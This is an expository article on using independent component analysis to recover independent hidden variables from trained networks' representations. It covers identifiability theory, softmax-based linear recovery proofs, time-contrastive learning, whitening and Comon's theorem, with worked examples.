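# Independent component analysis applied to learned representations to recover independent hidden variables

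## The problem and the two-step method

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for separating mixed signals. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) introduces it with the example of two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices. ICA recovers the voices from the recordings alone, without the weights, mainly by assuming that the voices are statistically independent.

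Over the past decade, researchers have also applied independent component analysis (ICA) to the vectors of numbers that neural networks compute from images, recordings or text. Under some conditions, each vector is a weighted sum of the quantities that produced the input, much as a microphone signal is a weighted sum of voices. ICA can then separate those quantities without labeled data.

### Hidden variables, representations and independence

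A scene contains one object on a table and one lamp above it. Two numbers describe the scene, the object's horizontal position s₁ and the lamp's brightness s₂. A camera turns the scene into an image, and the researcher sees only the images. Each number is a hidden variable (also called a latent variable, source or factor), and the pair s = (s₁, s₂) is the hidden state. The image x is the observation. Optics and geometry determine a function f, called the mixing, with x = f(s). This function is far from linear, because sliding the object sideways switches some pixels from table-coloured to object-coloured and leaves most of the others unchanged. The mixing is assumed here to be invertible, so no two hidden states give the same image.

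A trained network contains an encoder, a function that maps an observation x to a vector h(x), called the representation. In the simplest case, the representation has as many coordinates as there are hidden variables, here two.

Two variables are independent when the value of one gives no information about the value of the other. Their joint probability density is then the product of the separate densities, p(s₁, s₂) = p(s₁)p(s₂). Lack of correlation is a much weaker property. If a photographer dims the lamp whenever the object nears either edge of the table, position and brightness can have zero correlation because left and right cancel, even though the position is still a good guide to the brightness. Hyvärinen and Oja give a smaller example, a pair of variables that takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with equal probability. The covariance is zero, but whenever one variable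 is 1, the other must be 0.

Standard decorrelation methods, such as principal component analysis, remove correlation but do not guarantee independence. In their 2001 textbook, Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja illustrate the difference with two independent, uniformly distributed variables, plotted as points that fill a square. Rotating the square leaves the new coordinates uncorrelated but no longer independent, because a point near the right-hand corner can have only a narrow range of heights. Since the coordinates are uncorrelated both before and after the rotation, decorrelation alone cannot identify the original variables.

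A model is identifiable, in the strict sense used by Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. Their example of a model that is not identifiable is a simulated coin. A program draws a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so μ and σ can't be determined separately, even from infinitely many tosses. Most useful results establish a weaker form of identifiability, in which all solutions consistent with unlimited data agree up to a stated set of transformations. For the coin, these transformations multiply μ and σ by the same positive number.

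### Three grades of recovery

For a representation, the set of transformations decides how much a user can do with it.

The weakest grade is recovery up to any smooth invertible map. The representation holds all the information about position and brightness, but in an arbitrarily warped form. The raw image already meets this standard because f is invertible. The representation may be a shorter vector, but reading the position from it requires a flexible nonlinear decoder and enough labelled examples to train one.

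Linear recovery is a good deal stronger. Here the representation equals an unknown invertible matrix, the mixing matrix A, times the hidden state (papers say linear identifiability, and usually allow a constant offset as well). Borrowing a matrix that Hyvärinen and Oja use as an illustration, suppose

h₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂ and h₂ = 2s₁ + s₂.

The position is then (3h₂ − h₁)/4, a weighted sum of the coordinates. A linear probe, which is a linear regression from the representation to a quantity of interest, can find those weights from a handful of labelled images. Without noise, three suitably varied images are enough. Without labels, the user can't fit the probe, and neither coordinate controls the position or the brightness alone. For example, raising h₁ by one unit while holding h₂ fixed moves the object by −1/4 and brightens the lamp by 1/2. Moving only the object requires raising both coordinates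 by equal amounts, but nothing in the representation identifies that direction.

With componentwise recovery, each output coordinate matches one hidden variable, up to order, sign and scale. If the hidden variables include an object's position and the lighting, a user can read the position from a single coordinate. The user can also change that coordinate and pass the edited vector to the rest of the network, which moves the object without changing the light. Someone still has to look at a few images to learn which coordinate is the position and which direction it runs. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, consider this remaining ambiguity generally impossible to resolve, since there is no good reason to prefer measuring an object's position from left to right over right to left.

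### Why independence alone is not enough

Training a network to produce independent coordinates can recover independent hidden variables, such as position and brightness, if the data are a linear mixture of them and they are not Gaussian. This approach fails for nonlinear mixtures, because it is easy to construct a different set of coordinates that are also independent.

Suppose position and brightness are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Replacing each value with the standard Gaussian value of the same rank turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.9 into about 1.28. The pairs then have a round Gaussian distribution, which rotation doesn't change. Rotating them by 45 degrees and converting the new coordinates back to ranks between 0 and 1 gives two variables, y₁ and y₂. These are independent and have exactly the same joint distribution as position and brightness, but each is a mixture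 of the two. A scene with position 0.5 and brightness 0.5 has y = (0.5, 0.5), and changing only the object's position to 0.9 changes y to roughly (0.82, 0.82).

*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) sets out this construction for any number of hidden variables with smooth densities. Every angle of rotation gives another solution that is a smooth invertible function of the true hidden variables. More images do not help to choose between these solutions, because they all predict the same distribution of images.

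An older construction, by the French mathematician Georges Darmois, does not even start from the hidden variables. Suppose the camera has only two pixels, with intensities x₁ and x₂, and that these suffice to determine the scene. Keep x₁ as it is. For each image, consider all the images with the same x₁ and compute the fraction of them whose second pixel is no brighter:

z₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

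This fraction, z₂, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the value of x₁, so the two are independent. Together they determine the image. By the test of independence, the intensity of the first pixel therefore counts as a hidden variable of the scene, and the same argument applies to the second pixel. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning*, call this conclusion absurd. The example shows that independence alone is not enough to identify the true hidden variables.

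Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, turned such constructions into a general result, which they published in full in 1999. They showed that if the mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many solutions. Assumptions about the individual distributions do not help, since one can reshape each false coordinate to have any distribution. The result applies to unrestricted mixing and samples drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Data with an order in time, or a mixing function known to belong to a narrow family, can fall outside it.

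In machine learning, giving each hidden variable its own coordinate is called "disentanglement". Much work on it has added independence penalties to variational autoencoders, which are networks that compress data into a few Gaussian variables and reconstruct the data from them. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka see little reason to think that these penalties resolve the ambiguity, and they cite a large empirical study in which the results varied substantially with the settings and the random seed.

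### Training first, ICA second

The first step of two-step recovery trains an encoder h on observations and any extra structure the training task uses, such as the order of video frames or the knowledge that two images show the same scene. Under the right conditions, which the next section covers, the encoder undoes all the nonlinearity in f and achieves linear recovery, meaning that its output is a linear function of the hidden variables, h(x) = As.

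The ICA step takes only the representations of many observations as input and outputs an unmixing matrix W, chosen to make the coordinates of Wh(x) as independent as possible. Since Wh(x) = WAs, the step achieves componentwise recovery when WA has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column. In the example above, one correct W has rows (−1/4, 3/4) and (1/2, −1/2). Swapping the rows or multiplying either by a nonzero constant gives another.

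The false coordinates y₁ and y₂ from the previous section cannot arise at this stage. Getting to them from position and brightness requires bending the axes, rotating them and bending them back, and no matrix does that to evenly spread variables. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) notes that two linear maps in succession make another linear map, so a linear mixing leaves only an invertible matrix to determine. Independence can determine that matrix if the distributions have a suitable shape.

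The 1999 result still holds. The hard, nonlinear part of the problem has moved into the training step, which needs additional structure to solve it. *DSReg* (2026), which proposes a method for recovering the individual hidden variables of a simulated world, reviews the earlier identifiability results for nonlinear ICA and finds that each relies on an auxiliary variable, a condition built into the loss or a restriction on the mixing, all of which come from outside the representation objective. Anyone who applies ICA to a trained network is relying on some such structure, whether or not the people who trained the network intended it.

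Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) gave an early complete example of the two-step method in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*. They cut a time series into segments and trained a network to tell from a single data point which segment it came from. If the hidden variables' distributions change from segment to segment, for instance by fluctuating more strongly in some than in others, the network's last hidden layer becomes a linear mixture of some fixed function of each hidden variable. Ordinary linear ICA then separates the mixture. The function is typically something like the square or absolute value, so recovering the variables' signs requires a further argument.

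ICA is one of several choices for the second step. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) also starts from encoders that are linear in the hidden variables. When those variables are sparse, meaning that most are zero at any one time, the paper uses sparse dictionary learning for the second step, which describes each vector using a few active directions.

### History

Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, traces the theorems behind linear ICA to work on the Gaussian distribution from the 1930s to the 1950s, including papers by Darmois and Skitovich. Darmois's work therefore underlies both the positive result for linear mixtures and the negative one for nonlinear mixtures. Jeanny Hérault and Christian Jutten introduced the general framework in the 1980s as a way of separating signals, and Sejnowski, in *Preface to ICA*, credits Comon with stating it most clearly.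 Comon's *Independent component analysis, A new concept?* (1994) defined the task as finding the linear transformation that minimises the statistical dependence between components, and gave an efficient algorithm. Progress on the nonlinear problem then stalled for years. Hyvärinen and Morioka presented their 2016 theorem as the first rigorous and general identifiability result for it, but Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti later wrote that the first was probably a 2014 proof by Sprekeler and colleagues, which requires every hidden variable to have a different pattern of correlation over time. Further results covered stationary time series in 2017 and then data with an auxiliary variable such as a class label (*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*, 2018). In 2021 Horan and colleagues combined ICA with a method that flattens curved data while preserving distances, and in 2026 Nelson and colleagues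 extended this work to ordinary pretrained networks.

### Agreement between runs and agreement with the world

If the same network is trained twice from different random starting points and ICA produces matching coordinates, those coordinates may still not be the real hidden variables. Nelson and colleagues distinguish two properties that earlier work tended to conflate. A model has statistical identifiability if any two networks that minimise its training loss have the same representation, up to an allowed set of transformations. It has structural identifiability if every such network's representation matches the hidden state itself, again up to an allowed set of transformations. Both definitions allow a small error ε because real networks will never agree perfectly.

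A structural match implies a statistical one, because two networks that both match the world must also match each other. The converse is false, because two training runs could both learn exactly the coordinates y₁ and y₂ built above, and neither would have a coordinate for the object's position.

Proving that representations are consistent across runs takes weaker assumptions than proving that they recover the hidden variables. Nelson and colleagues prove that when a model's representations are consistent across runs up to a matrix, whitening (a linear change that gives the data uncorrelated coordinates of unit variance) followed by ICA makes them consistent up to order and sign, with no strong assumptions about how the data arose. To show that the resulting coordinates are the hidden variables, they have to assume that independent, non-Gaussian hidden variables exist, that the mixing roughly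 preserves distances, and that the network reconstructs its input perfectly. Anyone with two trained networks can test consistency by measuring how well they agree, but a direct test of recovery needs data whose hidden variables are already known, so many of the tests use computer-generated scenes.

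## When a trained network stores a linear mixture of the hidden variables

In most classifiers and language models, the final layer computes a score for each possible answer as a weighted sum of the coordinates of the representation h(x). The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. The answers are categories for an image classifier and possible next tokens (words or word fragments) for a language model. As a result, the logarithm of each probability is linear in the representation, apart from a term that all the answers share. Several proofs of linear recovery use this fact.

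### Two models with the same predictions

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such networks make the same predictions, an invertible matrix turns one representation into the other. The argument is short. Let the representation have m coordinates, and let each label y have its own vector u_y of m learned weights. The softmax gives

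p(y | x) = exp(u_y · h(x)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of exp(u_k · h(x)) over all labels k. Taking logarithms,

log p(y | x) = u_y · h(x) − log Z(x).

A second network, trained from a different random start, has a representation h′ and label vectors u′_y. If both networks reach the same optimal predictions, then for every input and every label

u_y · h(x) − log Z(x) = u′_y · h′(x) − log Z′(x).

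The two Z terms can be complicated functions of x, but they don't depend on the label. Choosing one label as a reference, calling it 0, and subtracting its equation removes them:

(u_y − u_0) · h(x) = (u′_y − u′_0) · h′(x).

Each side is now the log-odds of label y against label 0. One label gives one equation, so m further labels give m equations. Stacking the differences u_y − u_0 as the rows of an m × m matrix D, and the differences u′_y − u′_0 as the rows of D′, gives

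D h(x) = D′ h′(x).

If both matrices are invertible, h(x) = D⁻¹D′ h′(x). The matrix D⁻¹D′ doesn't depend on x, so the same matrix relates the two representations for every input. If the final layer also adds a constant to each score, the relation includes a constant offset.

For example, two networks might each have two coordinates and three labels. In the first network, D is the identity matrix, so the representation lists the log-odds of labels 1 and 2 against label 0. In the second, the rows of D′ are (1, 1) and (1, −1). An image with log-odds 2 and 0 has the representation (2, 0) in the first network and (1, 1) in the second. An image with log-odds 0 and 4 has the representations (0, 4) and (2, −2). The coordinates differ, but h₁ = h′₁ + h′₂ and h₂ = h′₁ − h′₂ for every image.

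The two networks' predictions have to match, but they don't have to be correct. Nelson and colleagues point out that the predictions will match if the true probabilities have a single best approximation and the networks are flexible enough to reach it.

The argument can fail at the inversion of D, which requires m linearly independent differences and therefore at least m + 1 labels. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. The smallest GPT-2 language model has more than enough tokens, about 50,000 for 768 coordinates. Image classifiers often have too few labels. The 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset give 999 differences, which is enough for a vision transformer with 768 coordinates but not for a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 2,048.

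Having enough labels doesn't guarantee that the differences between their vectors point in enough directions. Nelson and colleagues show that the diversity condition holds exactly when the covariance matrix of the label vectors has full rank, which anyone with access to the weights can check. Roeder and colleagues argue that the condition fails with probability zero when training starts from random weights. But D can still be nearly singular, and D⁻¹ then turns a small disagreement between predictions into a large disagreement between representations.

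Their experiments measured how well the best linear maps could align two trained networks. In a simulation with two coordinates and 18 classes that satisfied every assumption, the correlation rose to its maximum during training. For networks that learned to match the top and bottom halves of small photographs, alignment improved with more data and wider networks. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layer, to which the theorem applies, was much more similar across models than three earlier layers. The GPT-2 comparison is only a loose test of the theorem, since models of different sizes have representations of different lengths and don't make identical predictions.

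### From a second model to the world

This derivation doesn't involve the hidden variables, so it shows only that runs agree with each other. Linking a network to those variables requires an assumption about how the labels depend on them.

The simplest such assumption replaces the second network with the true label distribution. Suppose the true probability of label y is a softmax of the hidden state s, with scores v_y · s for some fixed vectors v_y. The same subtraction then gives D h(x) = D* s, where the rows of D* are the differences v_y − v_0. Hence h(x) = D⁻¹D* s. If D* is also invertible, this is linear recovery with the mixing matrix A = D⁻¹D*.

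Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, describe a world in which this holds. Their hidden states lie on the surface of a sphere. Each class c has a centre v_c, and the states in that class form a round cloud around it, with density proportional to exp(κ v_c · s). The number κ sets how tight the cloud is and is the same for every class. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

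p(c | s) = exp(κ v_c · s) / Σ_k exp(κ v_k · s),

which is a softmax with scores linear in s. They also assume that no two hidden states produce the same observation and that the class centres are numerous and well spread out, which is the diversity condition again. Under these assumptions, they prove that a network that minimises the usual classification loss (the cross-entropy, or average negative log-probability of the correct label) has a representation linear in s. The labels don't have to be meaningful. Their proof also covers a training task in which every image is its own class and the network has to recognise altered copies of it.

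If the hidden variables are the coordinates of a point on a unit sphere, they cannot be independent, because their squares add up to 1 and knowing some of them restricts the others. A theorem showing that the network stores a linear mixture of these coordinates therefore doesn't provide the independence that ICA needs in the second step of recovery. The assumption that label scores are linear in s is compatible with independent hidden variables, but their independence needs a separate justification.

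The linearity assumption also determines which function of a hidden variable the network stores. Suppose annotators label the scenes of the table and lamp by whether the object is near the middle of the table or near an edge, and the log-odds depend on the square of the object's distance from the middle. The representation can then match the labels perfectly with a coordinate for s₁², without storing which side of the middle the object is on. In general, training recovers a linear mixture of the functions of the hidden state in which the log-odds are linear.

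In simulations with five hidden variables, 100 classes and κ = 10, Reizinger and colleagues found that a linear map from the trained representation explained 99.8% of the variance in the hidden variables. The figure fell to 97.2% with ten hidden variables and 82.1% with twenty, although the theorem's assumptions still held. Tightening the clouds to κ = 50 reduced it to 65.5%. Breaking the assumptions sometimes lowered the figure less, to 99.6% with Gaussian clouds and 85.4% with clouds that followed the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution. With limited data and training, meeting the assumptions was neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for good linear recovery.

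They also trained networks to predict one categorical property of images from standard collections of computer-generated images and photographs, then decoded the other properties linearly. On Shapes3D, which shows simple objects in a room, the correlation between true and decoded object size rose from 0.21 using raw pixels to 0.99 using a trained image network. On dSprites, which shows flat shapes on a black background, the correlation for horizontal and vertical position reached 0.99, though raw pixels already gave 0.92.

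The theorem does not explain these results. The dSprites images contain three shapes, so the labels give only two differences for a representation with 512 coordinates. Shape is also independent of position in that dataset, so a network can predict shape perfectly without any information about position. The networks evidently kept information that was not needed to predict the labels. Linear decoding is also a weaker result than linear recovery, because a long representation can contain many nonlinear functions of a variable, and some weighted sum of them can reproduce it.

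### How many coordinates the representation needs

The argument with D assumed that the representation has exactly the right number of coordinates. Zhou and Klindt later removed this restriction. They assume, as above, that the true label scores are linear in the hidden state s, so the scores are V s, where the matrix V has one row for each label. Adding the same vector to every row of V doesn't change the label probabilities, so they subtract the average row from each row. The rank of the resulting matrix, n′, is the effective dimension of the hidden state, meaning the number of independent directions in which changing s changes the label probabilities.

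Their first theorem covers representations with at least n′ coordinates. At every optimum,

h(x) = A s + ν(s), with U A = V and U ν(s) = 0,

where U is the matrix of the network's own label vectors and A has rank n′. The first part is the linear mixture. The second part, ν(s), can be any continuous function of the hidden state, because it lies in directions that the final layer multiplies by zero. It has no effect on the predictions, so the loss places no constraint on it.

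In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, at least 1,049 of the 2,048 dimensions are unconstrained in this way, and ICA on the whole representation would mix their contents with the part the theorem covers. Projecting the representation onto the rows of U before running ICA removes ν(s) and leaves A s.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the network stores every hidden variable. If the labels never depend on the lamp, brightness is missing from A s. If they depend only on the sum of position and brightness, then n′ = 1 and the network needs to store only that sum, and ICA cannot recover position and brightness separately from it. Recovering all the hidden variables requires labels that depend on them in at least as many independent ways as there are variables.

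Their second theorem shows that with fewer than n′ coordinates, the best encoder is generically nonlinear, meaning nonlinear except in special cases, such as when two labels have identical true scores. The proof assumes that a linear encoder A s is optimal and derives a contradiction. With so few coordinates, the hidden state can move along a line where the true label probabilities change but A s stays at zero, so the network predicts uniform probabilities. At an optimum, no small change to the encoder can lower the loss, so at every point on the line, the average of the label vectors weighted by the true probabilities must equal their plain average. Because the true probabilities vary as exponentials with different rates, this equality can hold all along the line only if all the label vectors are identical. But then the network would give uniform predictions for every input, and a simple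 adjustment would lower the loss.

Zhou and Klindt checked the threshold with eight hidden variables, all of them relevant to 64 labels, so n′ = 8. They trained linear encoders and flexible nonlinear ones with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 coordinates, using three distributions of the hidden variables and ten random seeds for each setting. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and true probabilities, which is zero when the two agree. With 2, 4 or 6 coordinates, the nonlinear encoders achieved a lower divergence in every case. With 8 or 10, the divergence was close to zero for both kinds of encoder.

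These encoders received the hidden variables directly, so they had no observation function to undo, and the test compared predictions rather than representations. The test confirms that linear encoders are good enough with eight or more coordinates. The first theorem implies that a flexible encoder will become linear, and a separate experiment supports this. In that experiment, an invertible network transformed five hidden variables into observations, and trained encoders recovered the variables almost perfectly up to a linear map.

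Nobody knows the effective dimension for natural images or text. A language model has thousands of coordinates, but the world may well affect the next word in more independent ways than that. If so, the second theorem applies, and the optimal representation distorts the hidden state even with unlimited data.

### Time segments as labels

Hyvärinen and Morioka had used much the same algebra in 2016, with labels that required no manual annotation. Their method, time-contrastive learning, divides a recording into segments and uses the segment numbers as labels. The hidden variables are independent within each segment, but their distributions change between segments.

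In the basic version, the log-density of hidden variable i in segment τ is λ_i(τ) q(s_i) plus a constant, where q is a fixed function and only the multiplier λ_i changes. A Gaussian variable with mean zero and a changing variance σ² fits this form, with q(s) = −s²/2 and λ = 1/σ². An optimal classifier's log-odds for segment τ against segment 1 equal the difference between the log-densities of the observation in those segments, if the segments are equally long. Each log-density contains a term for how much the observation function f stretches space around that point. The term is the same in every segment, so it cancels. What is left is

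Σ_i [λ_i(τ) − λ_i(1)] q(s_i) + constant.

The network's log-odds are linear in h(x), so combining the equations for all segments gives the vector of values q(s_i) as a linear function of h(x) plus an offset. This requires the matrix of differences λ_i(τ) − λ_i(1) to have rank n, the number of hidden variables. Rank n requires at least n + 1 segments and hidden variables that do not all fluctuate together. The matrix has the same role as D* in the softmax argument.

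The ICA step needs the quantities q(s_i) to be independent, and Hyvärinen and Morioka's proof assumes they are. This holds within one segment, because functions of independent variables are independent. However, ICA would normally use the whole recording, and pooling segments can make the quantities dependent.

Suppose a recording has three equally long segments and two Gaussian hidden variables. Both have variance 1 in the first segment and 9 in the second. In the third, the first variable has variance 1 and the second has variance 9. The matrix of differences has rank 2, so the first step yields a linear mixture of s₁² and s₂². Over the whole recording, though, a large s₁² probably comes from the second segment, where s₂² also tends to be large. The correlation between the squares is about 0.08. Since ICA usually begins by making its coordinates uncorrelated, it can't return exactly these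 two squares. Adding an equally long fourth segment with the missing combination, variances 9 and 1, makes the squares independent.

In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) replace the segment number with any observed auxiliary variable, such as a class label or an accompanying sound. They note that hidden variables that are independent given the auxiliary variable need not be independent overall. Overall independence is likely if the auxiliary variable affects each hidden variable separately.

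The 2016 simulations satisfied this extra condition by design. Hyvärinen and Morioka generated 20 hidden variables and drew the multipliers at random, so the variables had no systematic tendency to grow in amplitude together. Time-contrastive learning followed by ICA recovered the functions q(s_i) reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures. Recovery improved with more segments and worsened as the mixing became more nonlinear. In a real recording, many sources may become more active at once, violating the condition. Running ICA on each segment separately would avoid this problem, since the same matrix applies in every segment, but would leave far fewer data points for each estimate.

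The linear mixture appears only when the hidden variables' distributions vary in a simple way. Hyvärinen and colleagues proved that if the auxiliary variable changes the shapes of these distributions richly enough, and the encoder is invertible, their training method recovers each hidden variable separately, up to a function of that variable alone. In theory, no ICA step is then needed. When both the mean and variance of a Gaussian change, the method yields a linear mixture of every s_i and s_i². Ordinary ICA isn't suited to this mixture because s_i and s_i² depend on each other.

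### Decoders that preserve distances

An autoencoder is trained without labels. Its encoder compresses an image into a representation, and its decoder g reconstructs the image from that representation. Nelson and colleagues derive an approximate version of linear recovery for autoencoders by limiting how much g can stretch or shrink distances.

Suppose two autoencoders produce the same reconstructions. We can map one representation space to the other by decoding a representation from the first autoencoder and finding the representation in the second that decodes to the same image. If both decoders preserve all distances between nearby points, so does this map. In ordinary space, the only maps with this property are combinations of rotations, reflections and shifts. The nonlinear ambiguity therefore disappears, and the unknown matrix must be a rotation or reflection.

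Real decoders preserve distances only roughly. A function is locally bi-Lipschitz with constant 1 + L if it multiplies small distances by a factor between 1/(1 + L) and 1 + L. Nelson and colleagues prove that the two representations then agree, up to a rigid map, to within

ε = c_D √(2L + L²) Δ,

where c_D and Δ do not depend on the model or on L. With L = 0, the agreement is exact. The square root makes the guarantee weaken quickly. Distortion of 1% gives a factor of 0.14, and distortion of 10% gives 0.46. Halving the error requires reducing a small distortion by about three quarters.

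The theorem requires only that the networks' outputs agree, so it also applies to the earlier layers of classifiers and language models, which the softmax argument doesn't cover. The decoder is then the part of the network after the chosen layer.

With perfect reconstruction, the world can again take the place of the second model, provided that the true observation function f also nearly preserves distances. Nelson and colleagues give an example in which f meets this condition. A white square moves horizontally across a black background. A small step to the right turns a thin strip of pixels white along the leading edge and an equally thin strip black along the trailing edge. The area that changes is the same wherever the square starts, so equal changes in position produce equal changes in the image. (The comparison has to follow the path of images in small steps, with suitable scaling, because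 the straight-line distance between two sharp-edged images grows with the square root of the shift.)

If the square can also change size, the condition holds less well, because moving a large square alters more pixels than moving a small one. Nelson and colleagues show that the distortion still has an upper bound when position and size have limited ranges, though the bound may be too loose to give a useful guarantee. The table scene has a similar problem, because moving the object changes the image much more under a bright lamp than when the lamp is nearly off.

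One experiment tested the theorem by training pairs of autoencoders on handwritten digits and varying how far the decoders could distort distances. Each decoder had three layers, with a setting α between 0 and 1 that bounded the distortion factor by 1/α³. Pairs with less distortion agreed more closely after the best rigid alignment, as the theorem predicts. However, the bound is tight at α = 1 because the decoder is then entirely linear, so the best guarantee applies to the least flexible network.

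The paper gives the difficulty of testing the distance condition in large networks as its main limitation. Its evidence for the condition is indirect. Earlier studies found that common techniques for stabilising training push networks towards preserving distances. This makes the condition plausible for trained networks in general, but doesn't give a value of L for any particular network.

### Imperfect training and ambiguous observations

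The softmax proofs assume a perfect optimum, which real training never reaches. The loss can also change very little when the representation is far off. If a rare token has a true probability of one in a million and a model assigns it one in a billion, its log-odds are wrong by about 6.9, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence rises by less than 0.00001. If the matrix D relies on rare labels to span some directions, the representation can be far off in those directions while the predictions look excellent. Nelson and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Nielsen and colleagues showing that two language models can have a small divergence between their next-token predictions and still have dissimilar representations. Nielsen and colleagues also found a different measure of distance between predictions for which closeness does guarantee similar representations.

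A related problem arises when the input determines the label with certainty. If an image definitely shows a cat, the true log-odds of "cat" against "dog" are infinite, and no finite representation can match them. Training can keep lowering the loss by increasing the scores, so the optimum that the theorem assumes doesn't exist. The next word in a text is usually uncertain, so this assumption is more reasonable for language models than for classifiers of clear photographs.

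The premise that the observation determines the hidden state holds less well for language models. Suppose a network predicts the label "right" from an image, and the log-odds of that label are 2s, where s is the object's position. If an obstructed image is equally consistent with s = 0 and s = 3, the correct prediction is the average of the two probabilities, 0.50 and 0.998, or about 0.75. The log-odds are then 1.1, the same as for an object clearly visible at s = 0.55, which is neither of the possible positions nor their average of 1.5. A language model often faces similar ambiguity, because opening sentences rarely settle everything about the situation they describe, so it needs a probability distribution over hidden states to make its predictions.

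## How linear ICA separates the mixture

Suppose training has achieved linear recovery, so the representation is h = As + b, where b is a constant offset. Subtracting the average representation removes b and gives every hidden variable a mean of zero. The scale of each hidden variable is arbitrary, because doubling s₁ and halving the first column of A leaves h unchanged. By convention, every hidden variable is usually given a variance of 1.

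### Whitening

The covariance matrix C of the representation has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariances of pairs of coordinates elsewhere. The hidden variables are independent with unit variance, so their own covariance matrix is the identity I. Therefore

C = E[hhᵀ] = A E[ssᵀ] Aᵀ = AAᵀ,

where E denotes an average over observations and Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. A user who has many representations can estimate C directly. Whitening then multiplies each representation by the inverse square root of C. The result is z = C^(−1/2)h = Qs, where Q = C^(−1/2)A, and

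QQᵀ = C^(−1/2) AAᵀ C^(−1/2) = C^(−1/2) C C^(−1/2) = I.

A matrix with this property is orthogonal, so it preserves all lengths and angles. It is a rotation, a reflection, or a combination of the two. Whitening has therefore removed all the stretching and shearing in A, even though A is unknown.

Hyvärinen and Oja say that whitening solves half of the problem, because it leaves only an orthogonal matrix to estimate. A general n × n matrix has n² unknown entries, while an orthogonal one has n(n − 1)/2 degrees of freedom. For a representation with 768 coordinates, whitening reduces the number of unknowns from 589,824 to 294,528. With two coordinates, only one angle remains to be estimated, apart from a possible reflection.

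Covariances can't determine the other half. If R is any orthogonal matrix, the covariance matrix of Rz is RIRᵀ = I, so every rotation of whitened data is also uncorrelated. Equivalently, A and AR produce the same C. In the earlier example, h₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂ and h₂ = 2s₁ + s₂ have variances of 13 and 5 and a covariance of 7. The mixture h₁ = 3.61u₁, h₂ = 1.94u₁ + 1.11u₂ has the same variances and covariance, even though its h₁ depends on only one variable.

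Whitening the earlier example gives

z₁ = (s₁ + 5s₂)/√26 and z₂ = (5s₁ − s₂)/√26.

Each whitened coordinate happens to consist mostly of one hidden variable, but a user cannot tell this from the covariances alone.

### Two binary variables at an angle

The remaining angle is easiest to see with binary variables. Let s₁ be −1 if the object is on the left of the table and +1 if it is on the right, and let s₂ be −1 for a dim lamp and +1 for a bright one. Both variables are fair and independent, so they already have mean zero and variance 1. The four possible hidden states are the corners of a square. Rotating the square by an angle t gives two outputs,

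y₁ = s₁ cos t + s₂ sin t and y₂ = −s₁ sin t + s₂ cos t.

The covariance of y₁ and y₂ is −cos t sin t + sin t cos t, which is zero at every angle. At 45 degrees the outputs are (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₂ − s₁)/√2. If the two hidden variables agree, y₁ is √2 or −√2 and y₂ is zero. If they disagree, y₁ is zero and y₂ is √2 or −√2. One output is zero exactly when the other is not, so they are dependent even though they are uncorrelated. Apart from the factor √2, these are the four points from the earlier example of dependence without correlation.

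The angle also affects the distribution of each output on its own. Excess kurtosis is the fourth moment of a standardised variable minus 3, and it is zero for a Gaussian. A fair variable with values −1 and +1 has a fourth moment of 1 and hence an excess kurtosis of −2, which Forré shows is the lowest value any variable can have. For y₁, the terms with odd powers average to zero, leaving

E[y₁⁴] = cos⁴t + 6 cos²t sin²t + sin⁴t.

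Because cos²t + sin²t = 1, the middle term equals 3 − 3cos⁴t − 3sin⁴t. Subtracting 3 from the total gives an excess kurtosis of

−2(cos⁴t + sin⁴t).

The kurtosis is −2 at 0 degrees, −1.75 at 15 degrees, −1.25 at 30 degrees and −1 at 45 degrees. It then falls back to −2 at 90 degrees, where the outputs are again the two hidden variables, but in the opposite order and with one sign flipped. A user who knows nothing about the objects or lamps can therefore recover the position and brightness by rotating the whitened data until the kurtosis reaches its minimum.

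### Comon's theorem

Comon's theorem extends this conclusion to almost any independent variables. Let z = Qs, where Q is orthogonal and the hidden variables are mutually independent, none of them constant and at most one of them Gaussian. Then the following three statements are equivalent:

- every pair of coordinates of z is independent
- all the coordinates of z are mutually independent
- Q is a signed permutation matrix, with a single entry of +1 or −1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere.

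Garrote-López and Stephenson (2024) state and prove the theorem in this form in *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis*. Whitening makes any invertible mixing matrix orthogonal, so the theorem also covers h = As for every invertible A. Any linear map that makes the outputs independent recovers the hidden variables, up to order, sign and scale.

The first statement helps considerably in practice because it means that checking pairs is enough. In general, variables can be independent in pairs without being independent as a group. For example, the product s₁s₂ of the two binary variables above is independent of each of them separately, although the two together determine it. Comon's theorem rules out such cases for linear mixtures of independent variables.

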